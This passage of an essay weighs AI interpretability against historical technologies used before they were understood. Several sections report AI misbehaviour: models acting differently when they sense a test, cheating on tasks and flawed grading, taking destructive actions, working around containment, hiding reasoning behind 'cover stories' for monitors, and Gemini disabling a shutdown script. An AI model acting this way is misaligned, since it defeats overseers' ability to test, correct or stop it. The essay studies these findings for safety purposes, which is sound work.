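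A person seriously affected by such a decision can also ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The explanation covers only that decision, and the Act doesn't require anyone to work out the computation that produced it. For most of the listed uses, the company assesses its own compliance.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them, some until December 2027, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice.

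| Setting | Mechanism | Reasons for a particular decision | Tested performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices, US | not required | not generally required | required, often by comparison with an existing device |
| Bank models, US | not required; interpretability is optional | required by a separate law when a lender refuses credit | recommended |
| High-risk uses, EU | not required | required on request for many decisions | required |

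### Models simple enough to read

A program used to explain why a neural network refused a loan may give the wrong factors. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders, courts and hospitals can often avoid this problem by using a model that people can understand directly.

In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Scallan (2026) interviewed Rudin about how she came to this view. Rudin had worked with the utility Con Edison to predict which parts of New York's power grid needed repair. The data were messy, with barely readable trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. She first tried a black-box method, but its suggestions made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could read them and point out mistakes in both the models and the data. The corrected models were much more accurate than the black boxes.

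Her group later built a model of three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product with a secret formula that is used in American courts. Anyone can see that the group's model treats young men differently, and a defendant's lawyer can object, though being readable doesn't make such a model fair.

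Rudin says complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones for loans, criminal risk and many medical problems, although many people assume they must be. She attributes this to noisy outcomes, meaning that two people with identical records may behave differently. She and her colleagues have proved that simple models can match complex ones under quite general conditions when the data contain noise.

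A rough calculation gives the idea. Suppose that a model is right in a share $p$ of $n$ test cases. The margin of error on that share is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 cases and a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, the margin is 2.8 percentage points. For one that is right 99 per cent of the time, it is only 0.6. In the noisy case, many quite different models will look equally good. Statisticians call them a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. When the set is large, it often contains a simple model, and a lender may as well choose that one. (The margin shrinks as cases accumulate, so a bank with millions of records might find a small but real advantage in the more complicated model.)

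Simple models are most useful when the inputs already mean something to people, as a person's age or debt does. A single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing. People also usually agree about what a photograph shows, so noise does much less to narrow the gap between a crude model and a complex one. Interpretable image models are still possible, and Rudin's group has built networks that justify an answer by pointing to similar examples. But nobody can write a short list of rules that translates a contract or repairs a program.

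Her argument is therefore a good reason not to rank loan applicants with a language model if a short scorecard would work as well, but it includes no alternative for work that needs a language model.

### When a model suspects a test

Because companies have no readable substitute for their language models, they rely heavily on testing them. Unlike a bank's model for predicting loan defaults, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which weakens the tests. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

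Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released in September 2025, shows why it matters. Researchers put the model in invented situations that tempted it to do something harmful. Earlier models had sometimes given in, but Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 per cent. It also remarked during some tests that someone seemed to be testing it. So the researchers looked inside:

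1. They searched the model's activations for patterns that went with treating a situation as fake or as a test.
2. They ran the situations again while suppressing those patterns.
3. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

More tests of the original kind would probably not have found this. If the model had misbehaved 8 per cent of the time in ordinary testing, the chance of a hundred clean runs would have been $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The model's good record came at least partly from the testing itself, much as an earlier overload made the Comet's test section last longer.

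The 8 per cent comes from situations designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5, and interfering with a model's activations can have side effects, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaved for real users. But this is the best example so far of interpretability correcting a safety result that looked perfect, and it supports Amodei's view that watching behaviour isn't enough.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in real use, on tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant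 difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a false purpose lowered it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that gave it a chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

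That line reveals much about the test's purpose as well as its existence, so peralice's result may be consistent with OpenAI's after all. Peralice's result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But peralice also found Fable 5.2 cheating on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, which suggests that its low scores elsewhere don't mean it has stopped cheating.

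Anthropic's figures also suggest that newer models are more aware of being tested. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's sense of being tested had shaped a real choice. The table gives the figures reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

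| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, the score measures how often awareness affected a choice but indicates little about whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The Sonnet 4.5 audit at least tried to measure both. Awareness seems to improve some models' scores and worsen others', so nobody can correct for it by adjusting every score by the same amount.

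Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did, its ability to recognize tests would be harmless. But researchers can't confirm that a model behaves this way with ordinary tests alone, because they need to know how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

### What goes into a release decision

Anthropic gives interpretability more weight in its published assessments than OpenAI or Google does, but treats the results as supporting evidence. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document released with the model in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was doing something wrong.

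This finding is useful because training a model to recognise a forbidden action won't help if the model already recognises it. Anthropic still released the model after weighing the finding with many others. It judged the model's behaviour in tests roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

Behaviour seems to have had more influence on the overall risk rating. During 2026 some AI models got around the limits meant to contain them. After such incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low in September, when it released Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also monitored the model's behaviour in use inside the company and caught rare cases of it working around safety measures.

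Anthropic kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but complained that the company's decisions about its risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic collects a lot of data, the scores rise a little with each model, and somebody decides whether they have risen enough to cross a threshold. He thinks this usually produces good decisions but may miss a model that makes a sudden jump. A test with a pass mark set in advance would be easier for outsiders to check, but it could also miss a danger, as several of the Comet's tests did.

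OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches the company uses: running fixed tests for known risks, monitoring models during training and use, and having auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Auditors can use interpretability as a tool, but it isn't one of the three approaches.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focused mainly on behaviour. It set "critical capability levels", thresholds of dangerous ability at which the company should add protections. For a model that might deceive its overseers, it proposed automated monitoring of the reasoning the model writes before answering.

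A model's written reasoning is easier to read than millions of activations, but it may not stay informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks several properties that let overseers catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. If that continues, companies will need interpretability more, because it doesn't depend on what a model writes down.

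### How close is Anthropic's 2027 goal?

Amodei aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even if that means by the end of 2027, Anthropic had about thirteen months left at the start of December 2026.

The tools can now detect some important problems. They exposed the effect of test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, and they indicated that Mythos 5 recognized when it was breaking rules. Auditors have also used them to find faults that researchers planted in models. Critics would now find it harder than in 2025 to argue that such work has almost no practical use.

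"Reliably" and "most" are much harder to establish. Anthropic would need to know what share of a model's problems its tools find, but nobody has a complete list of the problems in any large model. Researchers can estimate that share by planting faults, because they then know what there is to find. If an audit team finds eight of ten planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, so even this result would not quite show that it finds most of them. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arose by itself in training.

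Anthropic could still reach the goal, particularly now that AI agents can do much of the work of describing a model's parts. But so far it has shown only that interpretability can detect certain problems, which is far from a known and high detection rate. The June assessment of Mythos 5 also showed that finding a problem doesn't fix it.

### Doubts inside the companies

Some people who build these systems doubt that the present methods are good enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to Mills. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

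Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told her that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. One said that models smarter than people could trick their overseers, and that many existing safety methods would then fail.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. Their accounts of written reasoning are still consistent with the weakening that Taylor and colleagues measured. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

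Employees at both companies have also discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but, as Anthropic's spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." AI companies use their own models to write code and do research, including research on the next models, so an internal model could do serious damage without being used by a hospital, a bank or any other customer.

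## What the cases have in common, and where AI differs

People trusted most of these technologies long before anyone could explain them, but the delays range from zero to 180 years. The table compares the five histories with three shorter ones: powered flight, suspension bridges and the first large nuclear reactor. Steam has two rows because engineers explained its wasted heat and its bursting boilers half a century apart.

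| Case | First high-stakes use | Accepted mechanism | Lag (years) | What provided safety meanwhile | What the mechanism added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines: wasted heat | 1712 | about 1850 | 138 | low steam pressure | a limit on efficiency and a guide to design |
| Steam boilers: explosions | about 1800 | about 1905 | 105 | safety factors, better pumps, inspection | a safer joint |
| Scurvy | 1795 | about 1920 | 125 | lemon juice, later faster ships | a way to rank foods and spot a useless remedy |
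| General anaesthesia | 1846 | none yet | 180 so far | monitoring, training, safer equipment | little for everyday safety so far |
| Metal fatigue | 1842 | 1963 | 121 | safety factors, early replacement | inspection intervals |
| Powered flight | 1903 | 1918 | 15 | wind-tunnel tables, flight tests | wing design by calculation |
| Suspension bridges in wind | 1940 | 1991, still disputed | 51 | stiffer decks, wind-tunnel tests | a better account of why decks twist |
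| Hanford reactor | 1944 | 1944 | 0 | spare fuel channels | a diagnosis within days |
| Simplex method | 1948 | 2001, still debated | 53 | answers that users can check | a reason why slow cases are rare |
| Turbo codes | 1993 | 2001 | 8 | checksums | code design by calculation |

Several of these dates are judgement calls. For instance, axles were breaking before the Versailles crash of 1842. Nobody seems to have died because of the simplex method or turbo codes, so those rows start with first use or publication.

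### Flight, a bridge and a reactor

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, and the science of wings developed at almost the same time. In 1901 they tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and found that long, narrow wings worked better. They roughly doubled the ratio of span to width on their next glider, though they had no theory to explain the improvement.

Wilhelm Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia were meanwhile connecting lift with the way air circulates around a wing. Ludwig Prandtl, at Göttingen, extended the idea to real wings, which have tips, and published the theory in 1918 and 1919. For the best distribution of lift it gives

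$$C_{D,i}=\frac{C_L^2}{\pi A}$$

The left side is the drag that comes from producing lift, $C_L$ measures the lift, and $A$ is the span squared divided by the wing's area. Doubling $A$ halves this drag, so designers could now calculate an effect the Wrights had found by trial.

Flight only partly prompted its own theory, though Simon and colleagues list it with steam as a technology that did. Kutta was trying to explain Otto Lilienthal's gliders, which came first, but he published in 1902, before anyone had a working airplane. The theory also didn't make flying safe. Pilots kept dying from stalls, engine failures and weak structures, none of which Prandtl's formula covers.

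The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and broke up on 7 November in a wind of about 40 mph. For months its thin deck had moved up and down by a few feet while staying level, but on the last morning it began to twist. A federal report called it "very improbable" that resonance with the wind played an important role, as *A theoretical approach to the interaction between buckling and resonance instabilities* (2008) notes. Physics textbooks later taught the resonance explanation anyway, saying that the wind had pushed in time with the bridge's natural frequency, as a parent pushes a child on a swing. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* describes how later authors rejected this explanation, many of them relying on a 1991 article by Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan.

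The usual explanation now is flutter. As the deck twists, it changes the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushes the deck further in the direction it is already turning. A simplified equation for the angle of twist, $\theta$, is

$$I\ddot\theta+(c-gV)\,\dot\theta+k\theta=0$$

where $I$ is the deck's inertia, $k$ its stiffness, $c$ its natural damping, $V$ the wind speed and $g$ the rate at which twisting draws energy from the wind. When $V$ is below $c/g$, each swing is smaller than the last. Above that speed each swing is larger, until something breaks, and the wind doesn't have to pulse at any particular rate.

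Most bridge engineers accept some version of this, but a few mathematicians don't. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013) concluded that nobody had a plausible explanation, and *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) traced the twisting to the structure itself.

Bridge builders acted before there was agreement on why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. According to *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, wind-tunnel tests after the collapse convinced engineers that they needed such tests before building. The much stiffer replacement bridge opened in 1950 and still carries traffic. But wind-tunnel tests only cover wind. London's Millennium footbridge closed within days of opening in 2000 because its swaying and people's footsteps reinforced each other.

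At Hanford, also in Washington State, the theory came first. Physicists designed the B Reactor, which made plutonium for atomic bombs, from calculations and from experience with much smaller reactors. It started up in late September 1944, and within about a day its power had faded to nothing. Some hours later it revived, and then it faded again. John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi worked out the cause within days, partly from the timing:

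1. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, among many other substances.
2. Half of that iodine turns into xenon-135 in less than seven hours.
3. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium does, so a build-up of it stops the chain reaction.
4. Half of the xenon decays in about nine hours, and the reaction can then start again.

The earlier reactors had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect. The physicists' design needed only about 1,500 fuel channels, but the engineers at DuPont, the company that built the reactor, had made 2,004 as a precaution, without knowing what the extra ones would be needed for. Filling them overcame the xenon effect, which an otherwise excellent theory had left out.

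### A rough estimate of the lag

In order, the ten lags are 0, 8, 15, 51, 53, 105, 121, 125, 138 and at least 180 years. The median is halfway between 53 and 105, which is 79 years. Two of the ten closed within a decade. (Anaesthesia has no end date, but it will be in the upper half whenever the explanation comes, so the median doesn't depend on it.)

Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of cases that close within ten years could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. The result also depends heavily on choices that reasonable people would make differently.

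| Version | Median lag (years) | Closed within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The dates in the first table | 79 | 2 of 10 |
| Later starting dates | 50 | 3 of 10 |
| Earlier starting dates | 113 | 2 of 10 |
| Partial explanations count | 34 | 4 of 10 |
| Only undisputed explanations of the version in use count | at least 95 | 1 of 10 |
| Aspirin and thalidomide added | 62.5 | 2 of 12 |
| Hanford and turbo codes left out | 113 | 0 of 8 |
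| Only technologies first used after 1900 | 15 | 2 of 5 |

The later starting dates are those of the product people most have in mind: Watt's engine in 1775, the Navy's limes around 1860, scheduled passenger flights in 1914, the Comet and the oil companies' use of the simplex method in 1952, and mobile phones with turbo codes in 2001. The earlier starting dates are the use of lemon juice in 1600 for scurvy, Lilienthal's first glides in 1891 for flight, and the collapse of the Brighton Chain Pier in 1836 for bridges.

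The definition of a mechanism makes an even larger difference. If partial explanations count, the steam engine had one by 1765, when Watt understood an important part of why it was wasteful, and scurvy had one in 1907, when Holst and Frølich explained most of it. Under the strict definition, researchers still haven't fully explained turbo codes, the simplex method or the Tacoma Narrows collapse.

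The 15-year figure for technologies introduced since 1900 is the most encouraging one for AI, and part of the improvement is surely real, since later engineers had more science to draw on. But some of it arises because newer technologies have had less time to show long lags. For a method first used in 1948, nobody can yet observe a completed lag of more than 78 years.

If we count from 2023, the first full year in which the public had ChatGPT, a lag of 15 years for language models would end in 2038, one of 34 years in 2057, and one of 79 years in 2102. Amodei's forecast of reliable diagnosis between 2030 and 2035 implies a lag of 7 to 12 years, which is shorter than every median in the table. But he is forecasting less than a full explanation of the mechanism, so the fairest comparison is with the ten partial explanations, four of which came within a decade.

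### The cases that nobody remembers

These cases are not a random sample of the technologies that people have used without understanding them. LeCun's list pairs each artefact with the theory that followed, so it excludes any technology that still has no theory, such as lithium, one of London's examples.

If 50 of 100 unexplained technologies get a theory after 40 years and the other 50 never get one, someone who collects only the cases with a theory will find that every one was explained and that it took 40 years. They will miss the half that matters most to whether an explanation will come at all. Anaesthesia is the only case in the first table that clearly belongs to that half.

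Short lags are also missing, because a puzzle that engineers solve in a month rarely gets into a history book. Even penicillin's 24-year lag, well below the median of 79, seldom comes up in arguments about theory and practice. Doctors first tried the drug on a patient in 1941, and by 1965 biochemists had shown how it stops bacteria from building their cell walls. Nobody knows whether more short lags or more long ones are missing.

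Lists like LeCun's also leave out practices that never worked, such as bleeding patients with fevers, so "practice came before theory" describes only the practices that turned out to be good. This matters for AI because people disagree about whether present safety methods are more like lemon juice, which did prevent scurvy, or more like bloodletting.

### What brought explanations sooner

Four things might speed up an explanation: cheap experiments, a technology that stays the same while people study it, relevant existing science, and strong demand for an answer. The scores below are rough and may be biased by knowledge of how each case turned out.

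| Case and lag | Cheap experiments | Stable object | Existing science | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 0 | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Turbo codes, 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Flight, 15 | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Bridges, 51 | partly | yes | partly | less after stiffer decks |
| Simplex method, 53 | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Boilers, 105 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Metal fatigue, 121 | partly | yes | no | mostly after accidents |
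| Scurvy, 125 | not until 1907 | no | no | little while crews were healthy |
| Steam's wasted heat, 138 | partly | no | no | partly |
| Anaesthesia, over 180 | partly | yes | no | partly |
| Language models | yes | no | partly | yes |

The clearest difference between the technologies that were explained quickly and those that were explained slowly is how much relevant science already existed. Prandtl could build on decades of work on the motion of fluids, and the people who explained turbo codes could use the work of Shannon, Gallager and Pearl. What anaesthetists study does not change, and they have hundreds of laboratory studies of it, but nobody has a theory of consciousness to fit the results into.

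Existing science can help even when it is wrong. Koschnick cites the water wheel, where early predictions from the theory of fluids were usually wrong but gave engineers a better starting point for experiments. Traditional wheels had captured 30 to 40 per cent of the water's energy, and the improved ones captured 60 to 80 per cent. The Navy's wrong theory of scurvy did harm instead. Engineers could measure a wheel's output in an afternoon, whereas the Navy went years without properly testing its limes.

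When a workaround keeps people safe, there is less pressure to find out why it works. The Navy had little reason to study scurvy once its crews were healthy, and bridge builders could leave the argument about why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed to physicists. If companies find safety measures that seem to work on opaque AI, they may lose interest in interpretability too.

Explanations sometimes came quickly once the missing ingredient was available. Thirteen years passed between Holst and Frølich's guinea pigs and general agreement about scurvy, and nine between the Comet crashes and the Paris law. This suggests that for AI, which ingredient researchers lack matters more than the average lag.

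### What AI researchers have and lack

AI researchers can certainly run inexpensive experiments. In 2024, researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined a question that language models kept getting wrong, whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they saw that an open model was activating neurons associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. A date or verse written as 9.11 does come after one written as 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. A boiler engineer could never have removed a suspected cause and run the same explosion again.

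Being able to inspect a system does not guarantee a quick explanation of how it behaves. Mathematicians could record every step of the simplex method, but they still needed half a century to explain why it is usually fast, because the difficulty lay in characterising the problems people used it to solve. A language model's behaviour similarly depends on its training data and on whatever users type.

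There is some relevant science, but not much. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that neural networks are fully specified in mathematics and code, yet deep learning has relatively few theories whose predictions hold far from the conditions in which researchers tested them. Researchers often have no theory that predicts when a network will remain reliable. Small, deliberate changes to an input can also fool networks, and researchers find these changes easy to make and hard to prevent.

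Unlike ether, AI also keeps changing while researchers study it. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026, while the study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions took months. Researchers can keep a frozen copy of an old model, and a method that works on one model often works on the next. But by the time they explain a model's mechanism in detail, its users may have moved to a newer one.

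AI has one advantage that the technologies in the earlier cases lacked, which is that it can do research. AI systems already write most descriptions of neurons in the large studies, and in November they settled questions about linear programming that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. If they made interpretability research ten times as fast, a lag of 79 years would shrink to about eight. But they also help build their successors, and if new generations of models also arrived ten times as fast, just as many generations would pass before the explanation came.

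Two other differences make AI a harder case. First, steel and scurvy behave the same whether or not anyone is testing them, but a language model can recognise a test and change what it does. Second, every explanation in the first table drew on failures that society survived, even when individuals did not. American officials could count steamboat explosions, and the engineers at Farnborough had more Comets to test. Most AI failures so far have also left people able to try again. The people whose positions follow disagree mainly about whether failures of much more capable systems would do the same.

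### LeCun and Amodei

In Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, LeCun describes the present confusion in AI as a necessary early stage of trial and error that many fields have gone through. He sees nothing to fear in it and much to gain. The article adds the example of ships, which people built and sailed for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion in the nineteenth century.

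Steam, the simplex method and anaesthesia all fit LeCun's view that useful things come before the theory that explains them. Hanford doesn't, and turbo codes fit only in part, since Shannon had already calculated how good a code could be. The greater weakness of LeCun's view is that it doesn't address how long the explanation takes, so it holds equally well for a lag of eight years or 180. Cheng accepts the same order but doesn't share LeCun's optimism, and observes that no theory between 1948 and 2020 predicted that training a program to guess the next word would produce reasoning.

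Amodei wants the explanation to arrive before AI reaches "an overwhelming level of power". He doesn't think anyone can halt the technology, but he thinks people can influence the order in which things happen: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." The Comet is the best case for his view, because its makers tested the cabin thoroughly by the standards of the time and still needed to know how cracks grow. The Brockton boiler also supports his view. Anaesthesia is the main case against it, because anaesthesia became far safer while no one could explain how the drugs worked, and faster progress on the mechanism would probably have saved few patients.

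*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, argues that practical experience is enough while a technology stays within familiar conditions, but that safety often comes to depend on theory when people push it to extremes. If so, theory may matter more over time. The paper's example of steam is a poor one, because the theory of heat did little to stop explosions. The Comet fits the argument better, since the old rules of thumb no longer held at the height where it flew.

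### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They think AI companies are practising alchemy, and that for this technology alchemy will be fatal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mature field has theories that tell engineers which measurements are dangerous and what to do about them. An immature field has only the measurements.
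2. AI alignment, the problem of making very capable AI pursue the aims its makers intend, is an immature field.
3. Immature fields become mature through trial and error.
4. With an AI much more intelligent than people, the first serious error could kill everyone, so nobody would get to try again.
5. Companies should therefore not build such a system until the science exists.

Their main illustration is the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. The book's online supplement *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* recounts how OceanGate, which made the submersible, answered worries about its carbon-fibre hull by pointing to the sensors that monitored it. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the instruments recorded a lasting change in the hull's strain, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency.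 The hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

The Nares expedition fits better than the *Titan*. Without a correct theory of scurvy, the Admiralty's committee treated a clear warning about lime juice as a reason to carry more of it. In the case of the *Titan*, people knew enough to foresee the danger. OceanGate's director of marine operations warned in January 2018 that repeated pressure could damage the hull, and he was dismissed. Outside experts wrote to the company two months later. The *Titan* is therefore mainly an example of a company ignoring a danger that could be foreseen.

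Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the companies' safety plans to half a dozen alchemists' plans for making gold. Having several plans didn't help the alchemists, because none of the plans could work. James Lind's trial is a counterexample. He compared six treatments for scurvy with no useful theory, and one of them worked extremely well. But Lind could try the treatments on sick men and see who got better. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody will have that opportunity with a superhuman AI.

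The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, which the histories can't test. Steamboats and anaesthesia became far safer without much theory, which is strong evidence against a general rule that practice without science is fatal. But people learned how to make them safer by studying the deaths they caused. Hanford is the closest case to a first attempt at full scale. Even with a good theory and some of the world's best physicists, something important went wrong there, but the reactor stopped, which gave everyone time to think.

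Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with alchemy, but it doesn't refute the claim about second attempts. Refuting it would require an argument about what such an AI could do.

Unlike Cheng, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a science of intelligence is possible. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also in the supplement, compares the problem to fire, which chemists understand even though nobody can predict which ember will float off a burning log. Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure that any particular language model has a short, complete explanation. In 2025 they guessed that interpretability was between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needed to be. That range is too wide to be much of a measurement and mainly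 shows their pessimism, and they gave it before the neuron studies of autumn 2026.

### Nanda and Shah against Ngo

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind expects partial tools to reduce the danger a good deal. In one example from the team's plan for this work, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they didn't need to examine any of its neurons.

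In Robert Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview, Nanda hoped to pick up 90 per cent of the concepts a model uses 90 per cent of the time, and to fill the gaps with other techniques. Taken literally, that means catching a given concept 81 per cent of the time and missing it 19 per cent of the time. An equally good, independent second safeguard would cut the misses to $0.19^2$, or 3.6 per cent. If both safeguards fail on the same occasions, the figure stays at 19 per cent. Leveson raised this problem of shared failures as an objection to running three versions of one program. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* also argues for a portfolio of methods, but acknowledges that interpretability's problems don't look fundamentally easier than those of ordinary testing.

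Steamboats are strong evidence for this approach, because several partial measures made them much safer. But the Comet is evidence against it, because partial knowledge made de Havilland more confident than its tests justified.

When the team published its plan, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the reasoning behind it. He wrote that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can predict how they will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thought much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the fundamental problem.

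Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that many people disagree with Ngo about what is needed. He thought the vast majority of the world's progress comes from what Ngo called engineering approaches, which he took to include much ordinary academic science. He also thought several of these approaches, including monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe.

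Turbo codes are a good example for Ngo. Pearl's belief propagation and Gallager's long-forgotten codes were both essential to explaining them, though neither man had turbo codes in mind. Griffith's experiments on glass are another example, but the Paris law came some forty years later. Curiosity led to useful results in both cases, but too slowly to help anyone who accepts Amodei's dates.

The pragmatic plan leaves some room for this kind of work. Nanda and his colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to pursue it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it. They suggest checking exploratory projects after about two weeks for signs that the idea is working. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that such a system favours measurable results at the expense of understanding, because only work that beats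 a simpler method on a test survives. Franks and Lieb's experiment with firefly enzymes changed the prevailing view of what anaesthetics did, but it would have failed such a test because it made no operation safer.

Ngo and Shah disagreed less than their first exchange suggested. Ngo said he didn't believe that everyone will die unless somebody first understands intelligence deeply. But he thought that relying on engineering means relying partly on luck, and he wanted methods that would let people know in advance that they had succeeded. Shah conceded that his preferred methods might solve the problem without anyone being able to know beforehand that they had. Anaesthetists were in that position for more than a century and learned how safe their methods were from death rates. Aircraft engineers can now calculate how a crack will grow before an aircraft carries passengers, though the Aloha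 accident showed that their calculations can leave something out.
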